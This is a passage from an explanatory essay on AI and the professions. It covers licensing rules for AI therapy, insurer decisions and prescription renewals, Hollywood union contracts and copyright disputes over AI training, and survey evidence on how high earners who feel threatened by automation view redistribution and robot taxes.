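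NASW-IL put the matter slightly differently to potential members in *Governor Pritzker Signs Groundbreaking HB1806* (2025), asking them to join so that it could push for legislation that "supports and protects the profession". Almost any professional body would write something similar, so this is poor evidence of a hidden motive. Representative Nabeela Syed came closer to the economic issue in a statement from the Illinois House Democrats. She condemned companies for cutting costs by passing care to unlicensed or "non-human providers". Replacing therapists in this way could harm patients and would certainly harm the therapists.

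The law's exceptions only loosely match the risk to clients. The law exempts religious counselling and peer support, in which people with experience of mental illness help others, so an untrained person may still advise someone in serious distress. It also exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. People can therefore probably still discuss depression with a general chatbot, but a company can't sell a chatbot as therapy even if it was designed and tested for depression. The law's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the specific limits on therapists' use of AI don't, as written, cover psychiatrists.

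These gaps could have innocent explanations. Religious freedom limits what a state can do about clergy, other laws govern physicians, and a product that calls itself a therapist may attract more trust than a general chatbot. The risk is also real, since chatbots have encouraged delusions and given dangerous replies to suicidal users.

But a blanket ban makes it harder to find out whether a carefully built system works. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used it or joined a waiting list. Users with depression reported that their symptoms fell by about 51% on average. The trial suggests that AI therapy can be better than no therapy, which is what many people on waiting lists get. It doesn't show that Therabot could safely replace a therapist, because researchers monitored the conversations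 and compared users with people on a waiting list rather than with a therapist's patients.

After the law passed, the maker of Ash, another therapy chatbot, blocked users in Illinois. Nevada and Tennessee also have laws restricting AI in this field, according to the law firm Dechert. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) describes a bill that would require a licensed professional to validate a chatbot's mental health advice.

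The median social worker in the United States earns roughly $60,000 a year, far less than most lawyers and doctors. Their success suggests that wealth matters less here than a licence, an association and a cause that legislators find hard to oppose.

### California and insurers' decisions

Health insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care for lack of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the field, may do so, and they must consider the patient's own history. Insurers may still use AI to sort or approve requests.

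The California Medical Association, which represents the state's doctors, sponsored the bill, and Senator Josh Becker carried it. Insurers' associations sought amendments. Patients and doctors had much the same interest, since an insurer that refuses to pay for an operation harms the patient and costs the surgeon a fee. The software threatened doctors' income by rejecting their bills, not by doing their work, although the law also keeps jobs for the doctors who review claims.

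Requiring a human to make the decision does not guarantee careful review. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If the California rule is read carelessly, a doctor could comply by signing whatever the computer suggests. To find out whether the law protects patients, regulators would need to compare how often insurers refuse care, and how often patients win on appeal, before and after 2025. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed comparable laws in 2025. These laws have little effect on large employers that insure their own staff, because federal law largely governs those plans.

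### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has moved in the opposite direction from Illinois. In January 2026 it launched a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the trial as the first approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in such decisions.

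The patient confirms their identity online and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and whether the treatment still works. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It may renew that prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Complicated cases go to a doctor.

In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, the state's licensing division promised not to punish the company for unlicensed practice as long as it kept to the agreed terms. The state did not license the software itself. The division made a similar promise to doctors who let their names be used for the renewals. Patients can still sue. The agreement lasts 12 months, and either the AI office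 or the company can end it at any time.

Doctronic argued in its application that Utah needed the help because all but five of the state's counties have areas with too few primary care doctors. The company also has a commercial reason to want the trial. It sells video appointments with doctors for $39 each, and one of its founders hopes that AI will let each doctor look after thousands more patients. If that happened, doctors would still have to be licensed, but the country would need fewer of them.

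In the first of the trial's three phases, a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. If the results are good enough, doctors will then review renewals shortly after the system issues them, and later review only a random sample.

The doctors who oversee the profession in Utah learned of the trial from the news. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that each refill requires a new judgement about doses, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and complained that the state had let "AI or other financial motivations" override patients' safety. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

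State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they pointed out that a doctor was still checking every renewal, denied any financial interest, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. They also suggested that board members had broken open-meeting rules by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

Other doctors' organisations were also critical, though some were less absolute. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board in June asking for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The American Medical Association warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". On the other side, the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by a co-founder of the software company Palantir, has supplied a template for bills in several states that would license AI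 medical services. The institute's health policy director blames opposition mainly on doctors' economic fears, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

The board did not stop the trial, but its members now have more influence over it. By October, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a working group from the board was meeting regularly with the office to discuss new proposals. The office had removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, one of them for irregular heartbeats. It had also raised the number of renewals required before advance review ends. The company originally needed 250 in total, little more than one for each of the roughly 190 medicines on its list. It now needs 250 in each group of medicines.

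Even the stricter test can miss rare mistakes. If serious errors occur at a rate e, the chance of seeing none in 250 renewals is (1 − e)^250, which is still 5% when e is about 1.2%, or one renewal in 83. A group of medicines could therefore have a perfect record despite that error rate, which is why continued checks after the first phase matter so much.

The early results are encouraging but limited. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that reviewing doctors agreed with Doctronic in 91% of cases, and in 97% after a second review. In slides for the board, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, and that the system generally erred towards caution. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents, but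 no robust evidence yet that patients were better off.

Agreement between reviewing doctors and the AI is a limited measure of safety, because a doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may go along with it, and both may miss an illness that only an examination would reveal. In KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, criticised how Doctronic collects its data and objected that neither the state's usual medical rules nor federal regulation of medical devices was protecting patients.

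Utah expanded the programme anyway in October, adding three trials that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One of them includes first prescriptions for acne, so the AI will do more than continue a doctor's decision (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). Two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Their support makes it harder to describe the dispute as doctors against technology companies, since hospitals employ many doctors.

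### Protecting clients or protecting incomes

Economists have two main explanations for licensing. According to the public-interest account, clients can't judge professional work well, sometimes even after they have paid for it, so they won't pay extra for good advisers, who may then leave the market. Licensing can prevent that by setting a minimum standard. According to the private-interest account, which Milton Friedman and George Stigler made famous, professions seek licensing because it limits competition and raises their pay.

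The same rule can protect clients and benefit the profession. The economist Hayne Leland showed in 1979 that a minimum standard can make clients better off, but that a profession allowed to set its own standard will often set it too high, because its members gain from higher prices while the harm falls on people who go without help. A doctor can sincerely believe that prescription refills require a doctor and also benefit when other people believe it.

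It is therefore more useful to ask how much harm a rule prevents and what it costs than whether its supporters are sincere. Suppose a lawyer charges $500 for a simple will, a program costs $50, and a faulty will costs a family $20,000. The program saves $450, so it is the better choice unless it produces at least 2.25 more faulty wills per hundred than the lawyer does (450 / 20,000). For a client who would never pay $500, the alternative to the program is no will at all. The same calculation for a blood thinner might allow only a handful of extra errors in 100,000, since one error can kill.

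Almost no published studies report error rates of this kind for AI and licensed professionals doing the same work under ordinary conditions. For now, the best evidence on costs comes from rules that divide work between two human professions.

*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) examines state rules on nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training. Some American states let them treat patients and prescribe independently, while others require a doctor's involvement. Using differences between states and changes in their laws over time, the study estimates that stricter rules raised the price of a routine check-up for a healthy child by between 3% and 16%. Where rules were stricter, nurse practitioners also earned less and doctors earned more. The study found no evidence that looser rules increased infant deaths or the cost of malpractice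 insurance.

Those results support the private-interest account, at least for simple care. But infant deaths are a crude measure of check-up quality, because few of them depend on how good the check-up was. In harder cases, training seems to matter more. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compared nurse practitioners and doctors in the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals, where patients' arrival times largely determined who treated them. Patients of nurse practitioners stayed 11% longer, and their rate of preventable hospital admissions within 30 days was 20% higher. So a rule that protects doctors' incomes in simple care may well protect patients in harder cases.

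Neither study involved software. Unlike a nurse practitioner, software can serve an extra patient for almost nothing, so a ban on it harms the public more. But it can also repeat one mistake across thousands of patients before anyone notices.

A profession's conduct also helps show whether it is protecting the public or itself. Protecting the public is the more likely motive when complaints come from injured clients than when they are about low prices, like those sent to North Carolina's dental board. Exempting untrained people who do the same work also suggests self-protection. A profession worried mainly about quality should be willing to say what test software would have to pass for it to drop its objections.

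By that standard, the Utah doctors' case is still undecided. Their board asked for a suspension "pending further discussion", offered to help find safe ways to use AI and now reviews new proposals. If large, independent studies find that Doctronic makes serious errors no more often than doctors do, and the board still insists on a doctor's signature, the Cicero Institute's explanation will look much stronger. If the studies find that patients bled because nobody asked about an ulcer, the doctors will have been right, even if they also benefited from requiring a signature.

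## Film writers, actors and copyright owners

Anyone may write a screenplay or act in a film, so writers and actors can't rely on occupational licensing as doctors do. In Hollywood they have protected themselves from AI mainly through contracts with the studios. Novelists, musicians and publishers have relied more on copyright, a property right that lets the owner of a work decide who may copy it.

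What people owned largely determined which route they took. Hollywood screenwriters usually work for hire, so the studio owns the copyright in their scripts, but their union can halt production. Novelists usually keep their copyright, but they have no common employer to strike against, and competition law makes it risky for self-employed authors to agree on prices.

### The strikes of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike on 2 May 2023 and reached a tentative agreement with the studios on 24 September, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, began a strike in July that lasted 118 days, according to the National Law Review. Pay from streaming was also a major issue in both disputes, so the strikes don't show how much members would have given up over AI alone.

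The writers' contract makes it harder for a studio to use AI to pay a writer less, though it doesn't ban AI. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI-generated text can't count as literary material, and a writer who receives an AI-generated screenplay counts as its first writer. Suppose a studio pays $150,000 for an original script and $60,000 for a rewrite. Without this rule, it could generate a poor draft, pay a writer $60,000 to fix it and save $90,000. Under the contract, it owes the writer the full $150,000. Studios must also disclose any AI-generated material they give to writers, and they can't require writers to use AI.

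These clauses don't stop a studio from hiring fewer writers if AI lets each one work faster. The contract also didn't settle whether studios could use scripts to train AI. The guild only reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids it.

Actors faced a more personal threat because studios could copy their faces and voices. They won rules on consent and pay for these digital replicas. When a studio uses a replica made during an actor's employment, it must estimate how many days the actor would have worked and pay at least the actor's usual daily rate for those days, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*. The actor also earns residuals, which are payments for later showings. A replica therefore saves the studio little on the actor's fee, though it may reduce spending on travel, sets and crew. The writers' and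 directors' 2023 contracts had no comparable payment for AI use, according to Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023).

Requiring consent protects some actors much better than others. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) told members that a producer could refuse to hire someone who declined a scan. A star can decline and expect the production to go ahead, but someone hired for a day may lose the job. SAG-AFTRA (2023) announced that members had approved the contract by 78.33% to 21.67%, on a turnout of 38.15%.

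### Stars and people between jobs

Many members of both unions are not wealthy, though some are. According to the WGA's summary of its 2026 contract, a writer must earn $46,759 a year to qualify for health cover. The contributions on a writer's earnings don't meet the average cost of that cover until the writer earns nearly $190,000, and many who qualify earn less. For actors, the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists a minimum of $12,889 an episode for one kind of guest role in a half-hour series. The same agreement has special rules for regular cast members who earn more than $70,000 an episode.

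Creative workers also disagree about AI for reasons other than pay. The sociologist Alexandrea Ravenelle and colleagues interviewed 50 of them and sorted them into three groups. The "Hardly Worried" thought their own work was safe, and the "Heartbroken" expected to lose careers they loved. The "Hired Guns" often knew the risks but took paid work training or using AI. The sample is too small to show how common each attitude is, but the Hired Guns pose a particular problem for a union because they earn money by helping to build the technology their colleagues fear.

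### The contracts of 2026

The writers reached their next deal without a strike after about three weeks of talks. WGA (2026) reports that 90.38% of voters approved it. Their main concern was the union's health fund, which was strained by rising medical costs and a shrinking industry. The deal should bring the fund at least $321 million in extra contributions over four years.

The new contract keeps the 2023 rules on AI and adds one. A studio that licenses scripts, or the productions based on them, to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild, which can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers. The new clause gives writers no right to payment and no power to refuse the licence. A studio can therefore earn money from a script twice, while the writer may get nothing from the second sale and have to compete with the AI system trained on the script.

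Actors won more protections. From July 2027, studios will need an actor's consent before using their digital replica to dub a new production into another language. Studios also can't use an actor's replica during a strike if the actor could have refused the work. Without that rule, replicas could weaken strikes, the union's main source of power.

The hardest argument was about synthetic performers, AI-generated figures that look human but don't resemble any identifiable actor, of which Tilly Norwood is the best known. SAG-AFTRA was expected to propose that productions using them pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned in the role. This "Tilly Tax" would have been a robot tax imposed by contract. *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, in TheWrap, reports that studio sources called it a nonstarter because the studios' use of such performers was still hypothetical.

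The studios instead promised to use a synthetic performer in a human role only if it brings "significant additional value". Neither side defined the phrase, but SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argues that the uncertainty will deter producers. The studios must also notify the union and bargain, and the union can seek damages from an arbitrator if they break the rules.

He may be right, but a tax would have been more predictable. Suppose a synthetic performer saves a production $80,000, and losing in arbitration would cost it $200,000. A producer who sees a 50% chance of losing expects to be $20,000 worse off, but at a 30% chance expects to gain $20,000. The deterrent could therefore weaken quickly if arbitrators decide the first few cases in the studios' favour. More than 91% of voters approved the deal, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With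 Over 91% Approval*.

Both contracts run until mid-2030, a long time given how fast AI is improving. The state is involved in them too, because American law requires employers to bargain with a recognised union and exempts much union activity from competition law. But contracts with the studios do not bind AI companies that copy scripts from the internet, so the unions have turned to copyright against those companies. On 29 October 2026 the WGA's western branch, SAG-AFTRA and other unions filed a brief supporting the New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

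### Why training raises a copyright question

To train a language model, a developer copies enormous amounts of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but not the facts or ideas. AI developers argue that a model mostly learns facts, patterns and style, as a human reader does. Copyright owners answer that the developer has to copy whole works first, and the finished model can then compete with the people who wrote them.

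American courts decide such disputes under the doctrine of fair use. They consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant took and the effect on the work's market. British law has a list of specific exceptions instead of a general test. The exception for computer analysis of text and data covers only non-commercial research.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally but may not use pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching children to write well would produce too many rival books.

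Anthropic had downloaded books from two pirate libraries. The usual legal minimum for damages is $750 per work, and the maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000. For the 482,460 works in the case, damages could have ranged from about $362 million to $72 billion. In August 2025 the two sides agreed on $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before legal fees and costs. For many books, the author and publisher share the payment.

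A new judge gave the class action settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Copyright owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April, and valid opt-outs covered only 1,802 works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Many authors got nothing because they had not registered their books with the US Copyright Office in time.

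Anthropic paid the $3,000 to settle claims over pirated books, so it is a poor measure of what a book is worth as training material. Under Alsup's ruling, a company could buy one copy for $20, scan it and train on it without paying the author anything more. The settlement also offers authors little insurance against AI. An author who earns $60,000 a year and loses a fifth of it to AI-written books would lose $3,000 in three months. In return for the money, authors gave up claims over past copying for training, but they can still sue over what Claude produces and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

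The settlement set no precedent for other AI companies, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out. Another federal court had already rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters' legal material to build a rival research tool. Because Ross competed directly with Thomson Reuters, the case is a poor guide to how courts will treat a general chatbot.

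### Musicians and the British government

In December 2024 the British government proposed to let AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, protested by releasing an album of recordings of empty studios. Elton John and Paul McCartney also campaigned against the plan. Neither needs the money, and both said they were worried about young musicians. But they also own valuable rights that might have earned them less under a weaker law.

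The dispute delayed a data bill in Parliament, where the House of Lords repeatedly voted to make AI companies disclose the works they had used. The bill passed once the government had promised a report and an economic assessment (Slaughter and May, *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal*, 2026).

Only 3% of respondents to the government's consultation supported the opt-out plan, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Most responses came from creative workers and rights owners, and many used template letters, so the figure shows which side had organised but doesn't measure public opinion. Some AI companies also disliked the plan because they thought it would be stricter than other countries' rules.

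In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, the UK Government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option. It said it would gather more evidence before changing the law and would not intervene in the licensing market for now.

By early December 2026 the campaigners had stopped the change they feared but won none of the new rules they wanted. In August the government answered a petition for compulsory disclosure of training data by promising only to look at best practice. In October Caroline Dinenage, the chair of a parliamentary committee, was still asking in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026) which minister was responsible for the subject.

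The campaign was easier to win because it defended the existing law, so the musicians only had to make changing it politically damaging. But copyright owners find that law hard to use, because many companies train their models abroad, under looser rules, and owners often can't tell which works a company has copied.

### Suing AI companies and selling to them

Several large copyright owners have both sued AI companies and sold licences to them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025. News Corp licensed content to OpenAI in 2024, in a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and a few months later two of its subsidiaries sued the AI search company Perplexity. Universal Music sued the song generator Udio in 2024, then settled in 2025 and licensed its music to the company.

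Lawsuits can raise the price of a licence. If an AI company uses a newspaper's archive without permission and sees a 20% chance of having to pay $100 million, it would pay up to $20 million for a licence that removed the risk. If another publisher then won a similar case and the company put the chance at 60%, it would pay up to $60 million. Owners can also cite their licences in court as evidence that unpaid copying costs them sales. Judge Alsup rejected that kind of argument in the Anthropic case because he didn't think the law entitled authors to a market in training rights.

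Copyright owners who license their work want a share of AI's income, and their deals help the technology spread. A company with a large back catalogue may even benefit from AI, because it gains a new buyer for old articles and recordings. Working writers and musicians, however, have as their main asset the ability to produce new work. A licence that pays their publisher or studio may also help train an AI system that replaces them. Some may therefore want the power to refuse a licence, even when the copyright owner wants to sell one.

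Small copyright owners have less to gain from these deals than large ones. An AI company will negotiate over a newspaper's whole archive, but a single novel adds almost nothing to a model, and the cost of negotiating could exceed the fee. Collective licensing, in which one body sells rights for thousands of authors and divides the money among them, could help small owners. The British government acknowledges that the terms of most deals are secret, so it is hard to know how much of the money reaches the people who created the work.

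### Whether enforcing copyright is intervention

On a market-liberal view, enforcing copyright is no more an intervention than punishing burglary. Markets need property rights, and once those are clear, owners and AI companies can negotiate a price without officials setting it. By this reasoning, the British opt-out plan was the intervention, because it would have let companies use other people's property unless the owners objected. A musician could oppose the plan and still favour low taxes and free trade.

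Politicians decide how far copyright extends. Britain's 1710 copyright act gave authors 14 years of protection, renewable once, but protection now generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Copying a song also differs from stealing a car, because the owner still has the song. The main economic case for copyright is that it encourages people to create, but this doesn't settle how much protection is enough. Friedman, who criticised licensing for limiting competition, was one of 17 economists who in 2002 opposed a 20-year extension of existing American copyrights.

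The reply is stronger where a new technology raises a question that lawmakers never considered. If the law requires permission for training, copyright owners can charge for it, and if it doesn't, AI companies keep the money. Either rule affects who gets the income, so neither leaves the government out of the matter. But the market-liberal argument works well against piracy, because taking books from an illegal library was against the law long before they were used to train AI.

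Copyright owners who ask for strong copyright are usually asking for what they already wanted before AI, as taxi medallion owners were when they opposed Uber. Performers in Britain are asking for something newer. By 30 November 2026, more than 6,000 people, including Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet, had signed a letter calling for action on AI deepfakes (Bryant, 2026, *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*). *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that the actors' union Equity, which organised the letter, wants professional performers to have a property right in their appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. Performers could license their likeness much as authors license a book. Parliament would have to create this right, so the actors are asking for state intervention on this issue.

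## What surveys show about high earners who feel at risk

The performers who signed the letter on deepfakes and the taxi owners who sued New York chose to speak up. Most well-paid people in threatened jobs don't, so surveys are the main way to find out what they think. Nearly all of these surveys compare worried people with unworried ones at a single point in time, so they can show whether worried high earners hold different views, but not whether the worry changed their minds.

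### Fear and the gap between high and low earners

In early autumn 2020 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed people in 24 of its members. Busemeyer and colleagues, who had helped write the questions, studied the respondents with jobs. They measured perceived risk with three questions, which asked how likely respondents thought they were in the next five years to be replaced by a robot, a program or AI, to be replaced by someone selling a similar service through an internet platform, and to lose their job for lack of technological skill.

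The survey also asked about seven policies, after telling respondents to consider the costs and benefits for themselves and their families. People who favoured a robot tax were also more likely to favour shorter working hours to spread the work around, more generous benefits and a basic income. Answers about investment in education, retraining and digital infrastructure formed a second group. The researchers therefore gave each respondent one score for "compensation and protection", which mixes compensation with restriction, and another for social investment.

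Other things equal, respondents who felt most at risk supported compensation and protection about half a standard deviation more than those who felt least at risk. If opinions follow a bell curve, that is the distance from the 50th percentile to about the 69th. They supported social investment less, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Respondents with higher incomes were less supportive of compensation and protection. Support differed by more than one standard deviation across the full range of incomes. That is about twice the difference associated with risk, although it compares the very poorest respondents with the very richest.

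To find out whether fear affects high earners differently, Busemeyer and colleagues added an interaction, a term that lets the effect of income depend on perceived risk. Leaving out the other characteristics they controlled for, the equation is

support = a + b × risk + c × income + 0.10 × risk × income

Here b is positive and c is negative. Risk and income are distances from the average, in units of two standard deviations, so a high earner one standard deviation above the average is one unit from a low earner one below it. At the same level of risk, the high earner's support minus the low earner's is c + 0.10 × risk. For example, if c were −0.08, high earners would score 0.13 below low earners among people who feel fairly safe (a risk of −0.5), 0.08 below at average risk, and 0.03 below at a risk of 0.5. The gap would close at a risk of 0.8.

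Among people who feel safe, high earners support compensation and protection much less than low earners do, but the difference shrinks among people who feel threatened. In the study's estimates, high and low earners with very high perceived risk wanted these policies about equally. The interaction between income and perceived risk had a standard error of 0.01, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Graduates and people who used computers constantly at work showed the same pattern, slightly more weakly. High earners' extra support for social investment also shrank as perceived risk rose.

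Many high earners feared losing their jobs to technological change. The share of respondents with this fear was lowest, at roughly 30%, in the seventh of ten income groups, not in the richest. Among people with higher education, 32% thought a machine or program was likely to replace them, compared with 38% of everyone else.

These results fit the insurance theory well, but they come from a single point in time. People who already want a larger state may be quicker to describe themselves as at risk, and an anxious temperament could make people both feel at risk and favor a larger state. The survey lacked the detailed occupational data needed to compare perceived risk with actual exposure to technological change. The pandemic had also made many people unusually insecure, though Busemeyer and colleagues point to similar results from other years. The equation assumes straight-line relationships,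 so the estimated point where the views of high and low earners meet depends partly on how people in the middle of the range answered.

The researchers measured household income but not property or savings, so they could not distinguish a professional with a large fortune from one with debts. Perceived risk went with more support for each of the four compensatory and protective policies, but the researchers tested its interaction with income only on the combined scores. The study therefore doesn't show whether high earners who felt at risk moved mainly towards benefits or towards a robot tax.

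The OECD repeated the survey in 2024 and asked directly about AI tools such as ChatGPT. About 35% of respondents thought AI was likely to take their job within five years, and the share was similar at every level of education. Higher earners were still less keen on a basic income and better unemployment benefits, but income made no significant difference to support for a robot tax. This is roughly what we would expect if high earners prefer restricting automation to expanding benefits.

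### Exposed workers who expect to gain

People whose jobs are exposed to AI seem to lean the opposite way politically from people who fear it. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Western Europeans in more exposed occupations were less likely to support redistribution. They were also less likely to support the left or the populist right, which increasingly favours welfare spending, and more likely to support the mainstream right. The proposed explanation is that highly exposed workers tend to expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. Those who expect these gains to outweigh the risk of being replaced have less reason to want redistribution, because they expect to pay for it.

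This can be true even if fear increases support for redistribution, as the following invented figures show.

| What workers expect from AI | Share of exposed workers | Share of other workers | Support for redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| To lose | 20% | 15% | 60% |
| To gain | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Neither | 20% | 75% | 50% |

Among workers exposed to AI, 43% support redistribution, compared with 50% of other workers. Yet in both groups, support is highest among people who expect to lose. A researcher who compared workers by occupation would therefore conclude that AI makes people more market-liberal, while comparing them by fear of loss would lead to the opposite conclusion. If more exposed workers came to expect losses, average support for redistribution in their occupations would rise.

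The two studies also asked about different things. Busemeyer and colleagues asked about policies for dealing with technological change, while the other study asked about redistribution in general and party choice, which involve many other issues. A well-paid engineer could vote for the mainstream right because of its tax policy and still want a robot tax.

British evidence supports only part of this explanation. In *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, Green, Grant and colleagues (2025) found that 10% of British workers expected to gain from AI at work and 24% expected to lose. These expectations were related to experts' scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI, but also to workers' education, gender, age and sector. Two workers in equally exposed jobs may therefore expect different effects from AI, as assumed in the table.

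Green and colleagues found similar support for redistribution among people who expect to gain and people who expect to lose, whereas the table also assumes less support among those who expect to gain. The two groups differed over spending on education and training, and over immigration. So expected gains may not explain why exposed workers in Western Europe favour redistribution less. Exposed occupations also tend to pay more, and their members may have leaned right long before AI arrived.

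Some people expect to lose their job to AI and still think it will be good for their industry. In Jacobs's 2026 survey of four countries, among workers who thought AI would replace them, 54% of those who worked mainly for status expected it to have a positive effect on the amount of work available in their industry, compared with 44% of those who valued the work for its own sake and 23% of those who worked mainly for pay. A single question about the threat to a person's own job doesn't separate these optimists from people who expect their whole profession to shrink.

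### White-collar workers in Britain

Jacobs had more detailed data on the political views of his British participants. He placed 1,667 respondents on an economic left-right scale, using questions about redistribution and the regulation of companies. He then compared their positions with how likely they thought AI was to replace their own job within ten years.

Among white-collar workers, each additional standard deviation of perceived threat was associated with a political position about 0.14 standard deviations further to the left. There was no clear link among manual and service workers. The association differed between the two groups by 0.20, with a standard error of 0.06.

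A shift of 0.14 is small, but it is half the 0.28 gap between people in high-income and low-income households in the same analysis. If the relationship were causal, a very large rise in perceived threat could cancel the usual effect of a high income on economic views. Jacobs does not claim that it is causal, because people with left-wing views may be quicker to believe that employers will replace them with AI.

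These results don't isolate high earners, because white-collar workers made up about 70% of the British sample and included clerks and sales staff. Across the four countries, feeling threatened had no clear link to planning to vote for a right-wing or populist party among either white-collar or manual workers.

Jacobs found one sign that threatened workers might be easier to compensate. For each additional standard deviation of perceived threat, workers asked for a guaranteed income two to four percentage points of salary lower in return for leaving their jobs. They may value a job less if they think it could soon disappear. But pessimists may also ask for less in general, and the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

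### Slowing technology or paying compensation

Busemeyer and colleagues combined robot taxes and unemployment benefits into one score, but Gallego and colleagues asked about slowing technology and about compensation separately. Gallego and colleagues surveyed 3,100 people aged 18 to 64 in Spain's workforce in November and December 2018. Most liked new technology. Over five years, 53% expected it to have positive effects on their own job prospects and 19% expected negative ones. Better-paid workers, managers and professionals were less worried.

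After controlling for income, occupation and other characteristics, the most pessimistic respondents scored 28 points higher than the most optimistic on a 100-point scale of support for slowing the adoption of technology at work. They were no more likely to want higher spending on unemployment benefits or social services.

That scale had five answers, so 28 points is little more than one step. A shift of that size would move someone from wanting the government to speed up adoption somewhat to wanting it neither to speed adoption up nor to slow it down. Many of the worried workers may therefore have become less enthusiastic about technology without wanting to restrict it. Among respondents not prompted to think about any particular threat, 66% wanted the government to speed adoption up and fewer than 5% wanted to slow it down.

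Worried and calm people may differ in ways that no survey measures, so Gallego and colleagues also ran an experiment. Before the policy questions, a randomly chosen third of respondents answered three neutrally worded questions about technology at work. Another third answered similar questions about trade, and a sixth answered questions about environmental threats to jobs. The remaining sixth went straight to the policy questions. Because respondents were assigned at random, any difference between the groups' views on policy probably came from the earlier questions.

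People who had just thought about technology were more likely to want it slowed, but no more likely to want redistribution. Only this group had answered the question about their own prospects, so the researchers trained a program on those answers to predict how pessimistic everyone else was, using characteristics such as age, occupation and political ideology. Thinking about technology increased support for slowing it among people predicted to be pessimistic, but had no visible effect on those predicted to be optimistic.

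The experiment is better evidence of cause than a simple comparison, but it brought an existing worry to mind and did not create a new one. It also took place four years before ChatGPT, when routine workers had more to fear than professionals. Gallego and colleagues did not report whether worried high earners responded differently from worried low earners. (Later experiments have told workers about AI in particular.)

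Worried workers wanted more compensation in the OECD study, which included Spain, but not in the Spanish study. The wording of the questions may partly explain the difference. Both Spanish questions about compensation mentioned higher taxes, while the question about slowing technology mentioned no cost. Respondents to the OECD survey were told to weigh costs and benefits, but the questions did not name a tax rise for each policy. If the wording explains the difference, people may prefer slowing technology only when they are not reminded that they would pay for it as customers.

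### Following people who lost their jobs

A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, can show more directly whether people change their views. A person's upbringing and temperament stay much the same between interviews, so they can't easily explain a change in views.

*Explaining Social Policy Preferences* (Margalit 2013) uses a panel survey of a national sample of Americans, interviewed four times between July 2007 and March 2011, before and after the financial crisis. Margalit looked at large falls in household income, falls in perceived job security and job loss.

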